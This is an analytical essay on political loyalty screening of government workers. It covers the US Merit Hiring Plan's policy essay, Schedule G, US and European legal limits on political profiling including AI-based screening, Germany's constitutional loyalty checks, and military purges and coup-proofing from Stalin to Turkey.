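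The Washington Post reported the next month that interviewers had asked candidates for senior intelligence and law enforcement jobs whether the 2020 election was stolen. Two candidates who did not give the desired answer were not selected, though there may have been other reasons. The election was not stolen, so the question was a poor test of policy views. It mainly tested whether well-informed candidates would repeat a falsehood for the president.

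### The Merit Hiring Plan's essay question

In May 2025 the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) extended political questions to ordinary career jobs. In their Merit Hiring Plan, they told agencies to include four short essay questions in announcements for jobs at grade GS-5, a junior level, and above. Three covered efficiency, work ethic and commitment to the Constitution. The remaining question was how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities". Applicants had to pick one or two policies "significant to you" and explain how they would help carry them out. PEER (2025), a group that supports public employees, published the wording. Answers were limited to 200 words, and applicants had to certify that they had used neither a consultant nor AI.

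An applicant who answers this question by explaining how a procurement officer would carry out a particular order shows effort and some knowledge of the job. The order an applicant chooses as personally "significant" may also reveal ideology, though an opponent of the president could pick something uncontroversial. But every applicant who answers as instructed has to promise to advance part of the president's programme, so the question also tests willingness to make that promise.

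PEER complained to the Office of Special Counsel on June 11. PEER's *Trump Blinks on Loyalty Oath Essays for Job Applicants* (2025) reports that twelve days later OPM issued new guidance, under which applicants would be told that their answers "are not required and will not be scored". PEER took the change as an admission that the original plan was illegal. OPM said the questions "were never meant to serve as any sort of litmus test", according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*.

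A later OPM bulletin still required agencies to include the questions in announcements for most professional and administrative jobs, but forbade them to reject anyone for leaving the answers blank. The guidance compared the answers to a cover letter, and OnLabor's *The Loyalty Litmus Test in Federal Hiring* points out that few people who want a job would skip the cover letter.

### The lawsuit over the essay

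Three unions sued in November 2025, after the questions had appeared in more than 5,800 job listings, according to Axios' *Trump administration sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy*. The unions argued that the third question compelled some applicants to express political support, discouraged others from applying and let officials hire based on viewpoint. In April 2026 they told the court that applicants could not skip the question on the government's jobs website, FEDmanager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays* reports. If so, the website contradicted OPM's instructions, and applicants would have had no reason to think the answer was optional.

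The judge took so long that in June the unions asked an appeals court to order him to rule. On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole suspended the question, which had by then appeared in more than 70,000 job postings. He found that the unions were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in applicants' political beliefs, according to *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026). The postings included jobs for air traffic control specialists, nuclear materials couriers and crane operators. Crane operators are usually paid under a system for manual trades, and OPM had told agencies not to use the questions for jobs in that system, so some agencies apparently went further than OPM required.

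The ruling lasts only while the case continues. O'Toole also found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). Someone who applied in August might therefore still lose a job over the essay.

### Commitment to lawful policy or agreement with it

The government argues in its defence that officials work for an elected president and should be willing to carry out the president's lawful policies. An OPM official told Axios that the president has "the power of superintendence over the Executive Branch" and may ask applicants such questions. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said hiring decisions "cannot consider political or ideological beliefs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*.

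This is a good argument for asking about obedience to lawful instructions. An agency could ask applicants to describe a decision they had disagreed with and carried out anyway. Applicants could answer that well whether they supported or opposed the president. The Merit Hiring Plan instead asked them to choose one of the president's policies that mattered to them, which favours people who already agree with those policies.

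Critics object that the question screens out dissent. An applicant who would carry out an order but also warn that it was failing has little room to say so in 200 words on advancing the policy. Some people will not apply because they refuse to fake support. The plan also called for agency leaders or their designees to take part throughout the hiring process. According to *Judge stays Trump regime’s ‘loyalty question’ for federal job applicants* (Gruenberg, 2026), O'Toole took this to mean that political appointees would read the essays.

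No public evidence shows that an agency rejected a particular applicant over an essay answer. But such evidence is hard to find because OPM has promised not to score the essays. Without a score on record, an appointee who dislikes an essay can choose another candidate and write nothing down.

### Promotion

Agencies know more about their own staff than about outside applicants, so they have less need for an essay. OPM made the four questions optional for vacancies open only to current employees. But the government has added loyalty to some of the standards for judging officials. In 2025 OPM made faithful administration of the president's policies part of senior executives' performance reviews, and the State Department made "fidelity" a criterion for promoting diplomats.

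When loyalty is a criterion for promotion, officials have a reason to show it for years, not just once when they apply. Fidelity to lawful instructions is an ordinary requirement in a diplomatic service, and an ambassador who ignores them should not expect promotion. But a superior may treat a cable that warns of a policy's drawbacks as a lack of fidelity, and diplomats who want to be promoted may then stop sending such cables.

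### Schedule G

Trump created Schedule G in July 2025 for political appointees in posts of a "policy-making or policy-advocating" character. An older category, Schedule C, covers "confidential or policy-determining" posts. The definition of Schedule Policy/Career uses all four terms. Schedule G appointees need White House approval but not Senate confirmation, and they normally leave with the president.

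Official data showed nobody in the category for more than a year. Then an unannounced update in early October 2026 listed 25 people, 22 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Appointments off the books* (2026). The first had started on August 25, 2025. OPM did not propose a regulation for the category until September 2026. OPM said an executive order and published guidance had already established it, according to Newhouse's *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (2026).

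The Partnership slightly overstates its case when it argues that Schedule G has no checks without a regulation, because FEDmanager's *Schedule G Hires Need White House Approval* describes a central approval process. But White House approval is hardly an independent check, because the White House has the strongest interest in appointees' loyalty. Schedule G also does not yet have a rule like Schedule C's, which bars agencies from lending appointees to the White House.

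Twenty-five people could not replace the roughly 8,000 employees in Schedule Policy/Career, and neither could all the political appointees who don't need Senate confirmation. Trump had 2,571 such appointees in the two main categories after a year, compared with 1,793 for Biden at the same point, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The politicization of federal leadership*. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Trump is staffing up agencies with political appointees* that more than 930 of these appointees left in the first 18 months.

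Replacing many career officials with loyalists would require changes to career hiring, which by law must be based on merit. An agency might try to avoid that rule by abolishing a career post and giving its duties to a Schedule G appointee. This is conjecture, and no public evidence shows that an agency has done it.

### What language models change for employers

The time it takes to read essays no longer limits how many applicants a government can screen. Suppose 100 people applied for each of the 70,000 postings, and each wrote 200 words on the president's policies. At late-2025 prices, a mid-range model could score all 7 million essays for about $7,000, while human readers would need about 93,000 hours.

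A model could also search what applicants had posted online. Companies such as Fama already sell employers software that searches public posts for threats or slurs, and similar software could flag criticism of the president. Old posts are harder to fake than a new essay, because the writer had no job application in mind. But applicants can delete posts, software can confuse two people with the same name, and many careful people have posted nothing.

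Mistakes matter much less to the screener in hiring than in dismissal. Suppose half of the 100 applicants for a post oppose the government, and a test correctly identifies 77% of supporters and 77% of opponents. About 38 supporters and 12 opponents would pass, so the share of opponents would fall from 50% to 23%. The test would wrongly reject 12 supporters, but the agency needs only one hire. When only 2% of officials were disloyal, the same test flagged mostly loyal ones. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to sue, since most never learn why somebody else got the job.

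### What language models change for applicants

An applicant can have a model write the expected answer in seconds. Suppose half of all applicants sincerely support the president's programme. If applicants write their own essays, perhaps 80% of supporters and 30% of the others produce a convincing one, so a convincing essay raises the chance that its writer is a supporter from 50% to 73%. If they use a model, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and a convincing essay would raise the chance to only 51%.

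The ban on AI does not solve this problem, because it relies on applicants' honesty. Scrupulous applicants will write their own essays, some of them badly, while others will paste in a model's answer and falsely certify that they did not use AI. AI-detection software is unreliable on texts as short as these 200-word essays. The merit hiring plan's certificate could therefore favour dishonest applicants.

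Applicants can have a model write the essay and make them sound ideologically committed, but they still have to submit it. The question would therefore still deter people who find it degrading to profess support they don't feel, while opportunists would pass easily. That may suit a ruler who mainly wants officials who will not object. It is less useful to one who fears betrayal, because a person willing to sign anything for this president would presumably do the same for the next.

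### Disclosed uses of AI in government personnel decisions

White House rules from April 2025 classify AI used for pre-employment screening, hiring or promotion as "high-impact", so agencies should test it and keep people in charge of its use. The Merit Hiring Plan's essay instructions mention AI only to forbid applicants from using it. As of early December 2026, no US agency appears to have disclosed using AI to score the essays or to judge applicants' politics.

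The State Department has come closest to using AI in promotions. According to an internal cable that Reuters reported on in June 2025, the department's chatbot, StateChat, would help choose members of the panels that evaluate diplomats for promotion. The cable described choosing them by grade and professional skill, not by political views. The panels, not the chatbot, would judge the diplomats, including on the new standard of fidelity.

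## Legal limits on political profiling of public employees

In September 2026 a judge suspended the US government's essay question for job applicants, finding that the government probably had no legitimate interest in their political beliefs. His ruling concerned the grounds on which a state may reject or dismiss someone. Other laws limit the data a state may collect about its officials' political views. An agency that dismissed a clerk for wearing the wrong party's badge could break the first kind of law even if it kept no files, and one that kept a file on every clerk's politics could break the second even if it never acted on them.

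### Party affiliation as a ground for dismissal

When Richard Elrod, a Democrat, became sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, in 1970, he followed local custom and replaced Republicans on the staff with Democrats. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects speech and association, bars governments from dismissing ordinary employees because of their party affiliation. It made an exception for policymaking posts so that a newly elected government could carry out its programme.

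*Branti v. Finkel* (1980) narrowed the exception. A Democrat who had just become the public defender of Rockland County, New York, wanted to replace two Republican lawyers on the staff. The Court held that the employer must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well, whether or not the employee is labelled a "policymaker". A state university's football coach makes policy, for example, but party affiliation has no bearing on coaching. It can be an appropriate requirement for a governor's speechwriter, since it is hard to write persuasively for a programme one opposes.

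In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Court extended the rule to hiring, promotion, transfers and recalls from layoff. The governor of Illinois had frozen hiring, and his personnel office decided who got an exception. The workers who sued said the office looked at whether they had voted in Republican primaries and supported the party. A data company could now supply the same facts about every applicant within minutes, but using them to screen applicants would be just as unlawful.

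These cases still protect many of the officials whom President Trump moved into Schedule Policy/Career. The statutory phrase about "policy-determining" posts decides who loses the right to appeal, but it does not settle the question in *Branti*, which is whether party is a necessary qualification for the job. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government reads the phrase to include people who spend their time "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" draft regulations. Circulating drafts does not require membership in a particular party. The government has also weakened its position by forbidding agencies to consider party in these posts, because it would now struggle to argue in court that party is a necessary qualification. But some of the 8,000 do advise on policy, and a court might well let the president choose them by party.

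### What officials say

A search of officials' messages would mostly find opinions, not party membership. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher fired over a letter to a newspaper criticising how the school board handled money. Judges now weigh an employee's interest in commenting on public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. The Court applied this test in *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987) to a clerk in a Texas constable's office. After hearing of the attempt to assassinate President Reagan, she had told a colleague she hoped the next one would succeed. She won partly because she had spoken privately and had no role in policy or law enforcement.

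*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) took First Amendment protection away from what employees say as part of their official duties. A prosecutor had written a memo warning that a search warrant rested on false statements, and he said his superiors punished him for it. He lost because writing such memos was his job. The combined result is odd. If an agency searched its staff's messages for hostility to the president, a rude joke to a colleague might be protected, while a memo warning that the president's programme was failing probably would not be. (Whistleblower laws protect some memos, though not for officials in Schedule Policy/Career.)

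An official whom software wrongly labels an opponent also has a claim under *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016). A New Jersey police officer had picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother. Other officers saw him, and the next day his superiors demoted him, wrongly believing that he supported the mayor's rival. The city argued that he had not exercised any right. The Court held that the employer's motive matters, even when the employer has the facts wrong.

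Civil service law also forbids superiors to coerce employees into political activity, such as donating to a campaign, or to punish those who refuse. That law does not cover officials in policy-influencing posts, but a criminal statute does. Anyone who coerces a federal employee to vote, donate or campaign faces up to three years in prison. The statute probably does not cover a demand for visible enthusiasm about the president's policies, because its examples all concern elections.

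### What a US agency may record

The Privacy Act of 1974 grew partly out of the loyalty investigations of the 1950s and the White House enemies lists that the Watergate inquiries uncovered, as described in the June 2025 court opinion *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (FindLaw). One clause directly addresses political profiling by requiring that an agency "maintain no record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The Act defines "maintain" to include collecting and using, so searching old messages for political views may count even if the agency stored them for another reason. The clause also covers papers outside the agency's official filing systems, such as a printout in a desk drawer.

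There are exceptions if a statute expressly authorises the record, if the person concerned agrees to it, or if it is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. The Department of Justice's *Agency Requirements*, an overview of the case law, describes a 1977 case about a law that bars from federal jobs anyone who advocates overthrowing the government. The court held that the government could keep files on membership in groups that advocate this, but not wholesale files on political beliefs.

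The law enforcement exception is much wider. Several courts ask only whether a record is relevant to an authorised investigation, and one appeals court has counted intelligence and administrative investigations too. An agency could call a search of its staff's messages a leak inquiry and keep any political material it found. How long it could keep that material depends on where the official sues. The appeals court in Washington lets an agency keep anything that was pertinent when collected. The appeals court for the western states, however, ordered the FBI in *Garris v. FBI* (2019) to delete a memo about an antiwar website because the memo no longer served any investigation.

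It is unclear how the clause applies to a model's output. A written summary of an official's political posts is plainly a record of protected activity, but a score alone might not be. One court held that calling someone a "tax protester" does not describe how that person exercises any right. Another court found no violation when an agency kept letters in which an employee criticised it, because the employee had written them on duty.

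The closest precedent for online screening is *Gerlich v. Department of Justice*. In 2006 officials vetting applicants for the department's honours programme for new lawyers allegedly searched the internet for their politics and wrote notes about liberal affiliations on their applications. The department later destroyed the notes and printouts. In 2013 an appeals court allowed the case to continue, ruling that a judge could infer that the destroyed papers would have helped the applicants, because officials should have foreseen an investigation.

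### The suit over access to personnel records

The Privacy Act also lets an agency show a record to its own employees without the subject's consent only if they need it for their duties. From January 20, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave 16 people working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) administrative access to at least 14 computer systems, according to the unions' brief, EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The systems held personnel folders, job applications and health insurance data. OPM's acting director wrote that the agency was not about to change its systems but "might need to move quickly" later. OPM also cut off some career staff's access, so they could not see what the DOGE group was doing.

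The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and others sued on February 11, 2025, over DOGE's access to Office of Personnel Management (OPM) data. In June, Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had shown no credible need for the access and blocked it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025) reports that in December she let the case proceed because OPM had not proved that its new policies would prevent further violations.

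On October 20, 2026, Cote ruled without a trial that OPM had broken the law by disclosing the records and by failing to secure them. The government had argued that the case was pointless because DOGE's temporary organisation had ended in July. Cote answered that this "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of a repeat, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The government defeated a separate claim that DOGE had acted outside its authority.

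Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The unions want her to order OPM to delete any extracted data. They have also asked her to stop OPM from justifying access by a "need to be prepared" for future events, as EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows.

Nobody in the case has shown that DOGE sorted employees by their politics. The government says OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted the unions' data or shared it improperly, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). But the unions note in their brief that, according to testimony from OPM's former chief information officer, staff extracted personal information for DOGE personnel at least twice. The unions also say OPM chose not to investigate whether its records had moved to DOGE's systems. If so, the case may never establish what happened to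 the records.

The ruling makes it riskier to open every personnel system to a small team, which is how a profiling project would probably begin. But an agency decides its employees' duties. If its head ordered a personnel officer to find opponents of the president, the officer would arguably need the files to do that job, and a court would have to strike down the order on other grounds. Other judges have also been less receptive to such challenges. An appeals court suspended a similar injunction in Maryland in April 2025. In a case about other agencies, Judge John Bates ruled for neither side because it was unclear whether DOGE's staff were agency employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*.

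### Germany's duty of loyalty to the constitution

The strongest argument for some political screening comes from Germany, where civil servants must actively support the "free democratic basic order". The Constitutional Court has defined this order as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Many officials and judges of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, despised it and did little to defend it. Supporters of the duty argue that a democracy should not give people who want to abolish it the power of arrest. A police officer who rejects equal rights for some citizens can do a lot of harm with a gun and a police database before anyone proves an offence.

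Loyalty to a constitution also differs from loyalty to a ruler, because the constitution binds the government too. Officials can meet the standard even if they loathe the chancellor, but not if they would help the chancellor defy a court.

In January 1972, West German Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments adopted what became known as the decree on radicals. Authorities began routinely asking the domestic intelligence service about applicants for public jobs. They checked as many as 3.5 million people and rejected about 1,250, most of them on the left. About 260 people already in public service lost their posts. In 1975 the Constitutional Court upheld the duty of loyalty and allowed authorities to treat membership of a legal party as one piece of evidence about an applicant's loyalty. Brandt later called the decree a mistake.

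One of the people dismissed was Dorothea Vogt, who taught French and German at a state school in Lower Saxony and was active in the German Communist Party, which was legal. Nobody complained about her teaching. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that her dismissal had violated her freedom of expression and association. The court accepted that Germany had reason to demand loyalty because of its history, but objected that it demanded the same loyalty from every civil servant, whatever the post, and in private life as well as at work. Lower Saxony had already abandoned the decree and reinstated her in 1991.

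The judgment mainly helps people who already have a permanent post. In two earlier German cases, the European Court of Human Rights had treated the dispute as being about access to the civil service, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee. In *Godenau v. Germany* (2022), the court found no violation when the state of Hesse, which doubted a former teacher's loyalty to the constitution, kept her on an internal list of people considered unsuitable for state schools.

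### The disputes over AfD members

Current disputes mostly concern Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with millions of voters. The federal domestic intelligence service classified it as a confirmed extremist organisation in May 2025, but suspended the label within days, after the party sued. The AfD remains legal, and only the Constitutional Court can ban it. In July 2025 the state of Rhineland-Palatinate seemed to bar AfD members from public jobs, but then said it would examine each case.

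MOZ's *Polizei Brandenburg* reports that in June 2026 an administrative court provisionally stopped a former AfD group leader from becoming a civil servant because it doubted his loyalty to the constitution. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Verfassungstreue* reports that in August 2026 the federal police were considering what to do about an officer who was standing for the AfD. Both men had declared their party openly, so identifying them did not require software.

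The duty also applies beyond the far right. In November 2026 a court in Mannheim let the city of Karlsruhe refuse civil servant status to an employee who taught as a volunteer at a mosque. The domestic intelligence service considers the mosque close to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, according to beck-aktuell's *Zweifel an der Verfassungstreue* (2026).

Hans-Georg Maaßen, a former head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, argues in a right-wing weekly that politicians are misusing civil service law against the right and turning loyalty into docility (*Wie die Politik Beamte zu ihren Knechten machen will*, 2026). A dispute in Hesse suggests that the danger is real but does not only affect the right. In September 2026 the state's justice ministry was examining whether it could discipline judges and prosecutors who had signed a call to ban the AfD. beck-aktuell's *NRV antwortet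 Justizministerium* (2026) reports that an association of judges told the ministry that signing was not a disciplinary offence and offered the signatories legal help.

ZDFheute's *Debatte um Befehlsverweigerung bei AfD-Sieg* describes a German debate the same month, shortly before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, over whether police could refuse orders from an AfD government. Any party that wins control of a state also gains influence over the state's loyalty checks, so the German model depends heavily on courts to stop a government from treating its opponents as enemies of the constitution.

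### European limits on the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's top court ruled that the ban also covers data that reveals such traits indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations named the officials' partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation, which the ban also covers. By the same reasoning, the ban applies to a personnel office that infers officials' politics from their newspaper subscriptions.

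One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", such as their candidacy for a party. Another allows processing under a proportionate law that serves a substantial public interest, which gives Germany a basis for loyalty checks. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because someone who needs the job is not really free to refuse.

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer a person's political opinions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from such data. A ministry that used Kosinski's face algorithm on staff photographs would break the law. Researchers have found text much more revealing than faces, but the biometric ban would not apply if the ministry had a language model infer employees' politics from their emails, because the content of an email is not biometric data.

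A separate ban on social scoring might apply if a ministry scored officials' private behaviour and punished them for it at work. The ban covers harmful treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from. But a ministry would presumably argue that an official's public posts are relevant to the job.

The email system would count as high-risk, a category that includes AI used to select applicants, monitor workers or decide on promotion and dismissal. High-risk systems are legal, but an employer must provide human oversight, keep logs and tell workers before using one. These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. Until then, officials have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

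### Why these rules are hard to enforce

A dismissed US official who alleges political bias must show that politics was a motivating factor. The agency can still win by showing that it would have dismissed the official anyway. If the agency gives no reason, as it can with an at-will employee, there may be little evidence of its motive or of whether it would have dismissed the official anyway.

A statistical pattern can help plaintiffs show that dismissals were political. Suppose an office has 400 at-will officials, half of them registered Democrats, and the agency dismisses 40 people, of whom 36 are Democrats. Random selection would produce an imbalance this large less than once in ten million times. The plaintiffs could find the officials' party registration in voter files, as researchers have done. The agency would then have to explain the pattern, perhaps by showing that it had closed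 a unit where most of the staff were Democrats. But plaintiffs would not have this kind of evidence if the agency dismissed only three carefully chosen people.

Both kinds of rule are weaker in national security cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the reasons for denying a security clearance. An official whose job requires a clearance can therefore lose the clearance and the job without an outsider examining whether the suspicion was justified. The GDPR does not cover national security, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

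Torsten Leander, a carpenter, lost a temporary job at a Swedish naval museum in 1979 because of a secret file kept by the police, which he was not allowed to see. The European Court of Human Rights found in 1987 that Sweden's safeguards were adequate. Ten years later he saw the file, which contained nothing to show that he was a security risk, and the government paid him compensation.

Many of the people who should enforce these rules answer to the executive. The US Office of Special Counsel investigates political coercion, but Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, and Dellinger dropped his lawsuit after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect. Only the Justice Department can prosecute violations of the criminal ban on coercion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the department's staff must tell another official in the same department about any record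 that the Privacy Act forbids.

EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, which makes them better placed to investigate a ministry. But in 2012 Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, and the EU's top court did not rule against it until 2014. Germany exempts most public bodies from GDPR fines. Since April 2024, German federal agencies have also been able to dismiss civil servants by their own order instead of having to ask a court, so the official now has to sue to contest the dismissal.

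Individual lawsuits are a weak substitute for an enforcer. In 2012 the US Supreme Court held that the Privacy Act compensates people for proven financial loss, not for distress, and ruled against a pilot after one agency had unlawfully told another that he had HIV. An official whom an agency has profiled but not yet dismissed would usually have no financial loss. AFGE sought a court order instead of money, but Cote's final ruling on the law came 21 months after OPM opened its systems. By then, many of the DOGE staff had left the government.

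## Purges of military officers and their effect on fighting power

Most governments can reassign or retire a general without proving misconduct, so officers have less job protection than many civil servants. Rulers also have more reason to fear officers. Coups remove about three quarters of the dictators who lose power, according to *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset on the removal of officers. But a ruler who weakens the army to prevent a coup may later need it to fight a war.

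### The tools of coup-proofing

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to make a military coup less likely. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), the standard account, studies Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted groups, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies to watch the officers and each other. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) adds the everyday rules on promotion, training, command and information. Each measure hinders fighting units in much the same way as it hinders plotters.

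| Measure | How it hinders a coup | What it costs in battle |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting loyal officers and sidelining successful ones | Commanders depend on the ruler and have no following of their own | Less able people lead the troops |
| Building a rival force | Plotters would have to defeat it as well | The best troops and weapons stay near the capital |
| Centralising command and rotating officers | Nobody can move many units without permission | Units react slowly, under commanders who hardly know them |
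| Restricting large exercises | Plotters have no excuse to move tanks towards the capital | Units never practise fighting together |
| Restricting contact between units | Plotters can't coordinate | Units don't know what is happening beside them |

A purge removes the officers a ruler already distrusts. It also teaches those who remain that bad news is dangerous to report.

Shortly before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. As Quinlivan describes, Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to its Republican Guard and two favoured divisions, which it held back, so the divisions that made the first assault had older tanks. Nearly all of Syria's T-62s eventually fought, but mostly in desperate attacks after Syria had lost the advantage of surprise.

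Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about how rulers who fear coups treat military skill. Quinlivan thinks these rulers encouraged technical expertise, because a well-trained officer sees how many units a coup would need, and every extra conspirator makes discovery more likely. Talmadge argues that such rulers hold expertise back, since an officer who wins battles can also gain the troops' loyalty. Both could be right about different kinds of skill, because a ruler can safely send officers to staff college while forbidding the large exercises in which they would learn to move a division.

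Coup-proofing does not eliminate the risk of a coup. Erica De Bruin (cited in Talmadge) found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed but do not make attempts rarer. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that the measures give rulers more time but leave the underlying risk high. They may also encourage rebellion. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argues that this happens mainly when the risk of a coup is high, because the ruler then hesitates to send loyal units away to fight rebels. However, Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing senior officers can deter unrest by showing that the regime can remove powerful people.

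### When rulers purge their officers

Purging the army when a coup looks likely can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge elites when a coup is least likely to succeed. In the formal model, officers see a purge begin and decide whether to rebel now or wait. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, *p*₂ the chance that it would succeed later without a purge, and *c* the size of the purge. The purge cuts the later chance to *p*₂ / (1 + *c*). Officers tolerate the purge as long as this reduced chance is at least *p*₁, so the largest purge they will tolerate is *c* = *p*₂ / *p*₁ − 1.

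Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of succeeding today and a 60% chance next year. The ruler can choose a purge of size 2, which cuts next year's chance to 20%, so the officers gain nothing by rebelling now. If the chance today were 60%, any purge would give them a reason to act at once.

The best opportunity to purge officers often comes just after a successful coup, when everyone has seen that the new ruler has enough armed support. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them later attempted a coup, but too few soldiers joined him, and Nimeiry had him executed.

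To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to record purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Sudduth counted a removal only if it seemed aimed at a rival, a critic or a suspected plotter. Such purges occurred in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule. Sudduth reports strong support for the argument. The main weakness is that nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so the test relies on estimates of that risk and on how recently a leader seized power. News reports also miss quiet removals.

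The newer dataset in *Purging Militaries* covers 1,007 purges from 1965 to 2005. At least one purge occurred in about a quarter of country-years in most regions, and in 18% in Latin America. The rate is higher than in earlier data partly because *Purging Militaries* counts every removal and records the apparent reason separately, since a dictator can always cite incompetence as the reason for removing a rival.

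### The Red Army and the defeats of 1941

In 1937 and 1938 Stalin removed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and, by the usual count, 154 of its 186 division commanders. The historian Roger Reese found in Soviet archives that the army discharged about 34,000 officers in those two years and had taken back roughly 11,500 by 1940. These losses were much lower than historians' earlier estimates of a quarter to a half of all officers. Konstantin Rokossovsky, whom the secret police had beaten in prison, was among those who returned, and he became one of the best Soviet commanders of the Second World War.

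The purge of the Soviet army hit hardest at the top, where experience takes longest to replace. In May 1937 Stalin also restored political commissars, who had to countersign commanders' orders. The army performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. When Germany invaded in June 1941, it destroyed or captured whole Soviet armies within weeks, and the purge may help explain those losses.

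The Red Army's defeats in 1941 had causes other than Stalin's purge of its officers. The army had roughly tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, so most of its officers would have been new to their posts even without a purge. Stalin had also ignored warnings of the German attack and left his troops badly placed to meet it. France had not purged its officers, and Germany defeated it in six weeks in 1940. In August 1939, with the purge barely over, Soviet troops under Georgy Zhukov had beaten a Japanese force in Mongolia with a well-coordinated tank attack.

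Stalin's purge of Red Army officers probably made the army's later defeats worse, but nobody can say by how much. Its effect on the remaining officers may have mattered more than the loss of those purged. Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov analysed more than 100 million Red Army personnel records. They found that soldiers from places that had suffered more repression before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to desert, but won fewer medals for bravery. The researchers conclude that fear made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative. They measured repression of the general population, so the study is only indirect evidence of how the purge affected the remaining officers.

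The damage was partly reversible. Talmadge notes that Stalin moved towards practices suited to war as Germany became the greatest threat to his rule, and that the army improved with Allied aid. In October 1942, for example, Stalin took away the commissars' share of command.

### Iraq before and after 2003

Saddam Hussein made a similar change during his war with Iran. The Republican Guard began the war in 1980 as a single brigade that protected him from coups. In March 1987, according to Quinlivan, he met his commanders to discuss the possibility of defeat, and the Guard then grew from about seven brigades to 28. That was too many to fill with men from his home region, so the regime drafted students and transferred competent officers from the regular army. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses captured documents and new histories of the war to show that Iraqi units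 fought much better after Saddam changed the rules on promotion, training and command.

The old distrust persisted. The army's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. After losing that war, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard to protect himself from threats that included the Republican Guard.

Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation of Iraq, disbanded the country's armed forces in May 2003, when they had about 385,000 members. He argued that the army had already gone home and that recalling it would have alarmed the Shi'a and the Kurds, whom it had oppressed. Both points have some force. But his order also deprived trained, armed men of pay and status, and some of them joined the insurgency. A former colonel known as Haji Bakr later helped build the Islamic State.

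The new Iraqi army then acquired some of the old one's faults. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki gave commands to loyalists and issued orders through his own office, bypassing the chain of command. In June 2014 perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took the city of Mosul from a garrison several times as large. Corruption contributed at least as much as politics to the defeat, since many of the soldiers on the payroll did not exist or never turned up.

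### Turkey's missing pilots

Less than two weeks after the coup attempt of July 2016, a Turkish decree dismissed 149 generals and admirals, about 40% of the total. Thousands of lower-ranking officers were dismissed later, many of them after screening with the navy's FETÖ-Meter and similar checks. Some of those dismissed had certainly taken part in the coup attempt, including pilots who bombed the parliament, and no government could have kept them.

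The air force struggled most because fighter pilots take years to train. Analysts estimated that it went from more than one pilot per fighter jet to fewer than one. The government ordered former air force pilots who had joined airlines to return.

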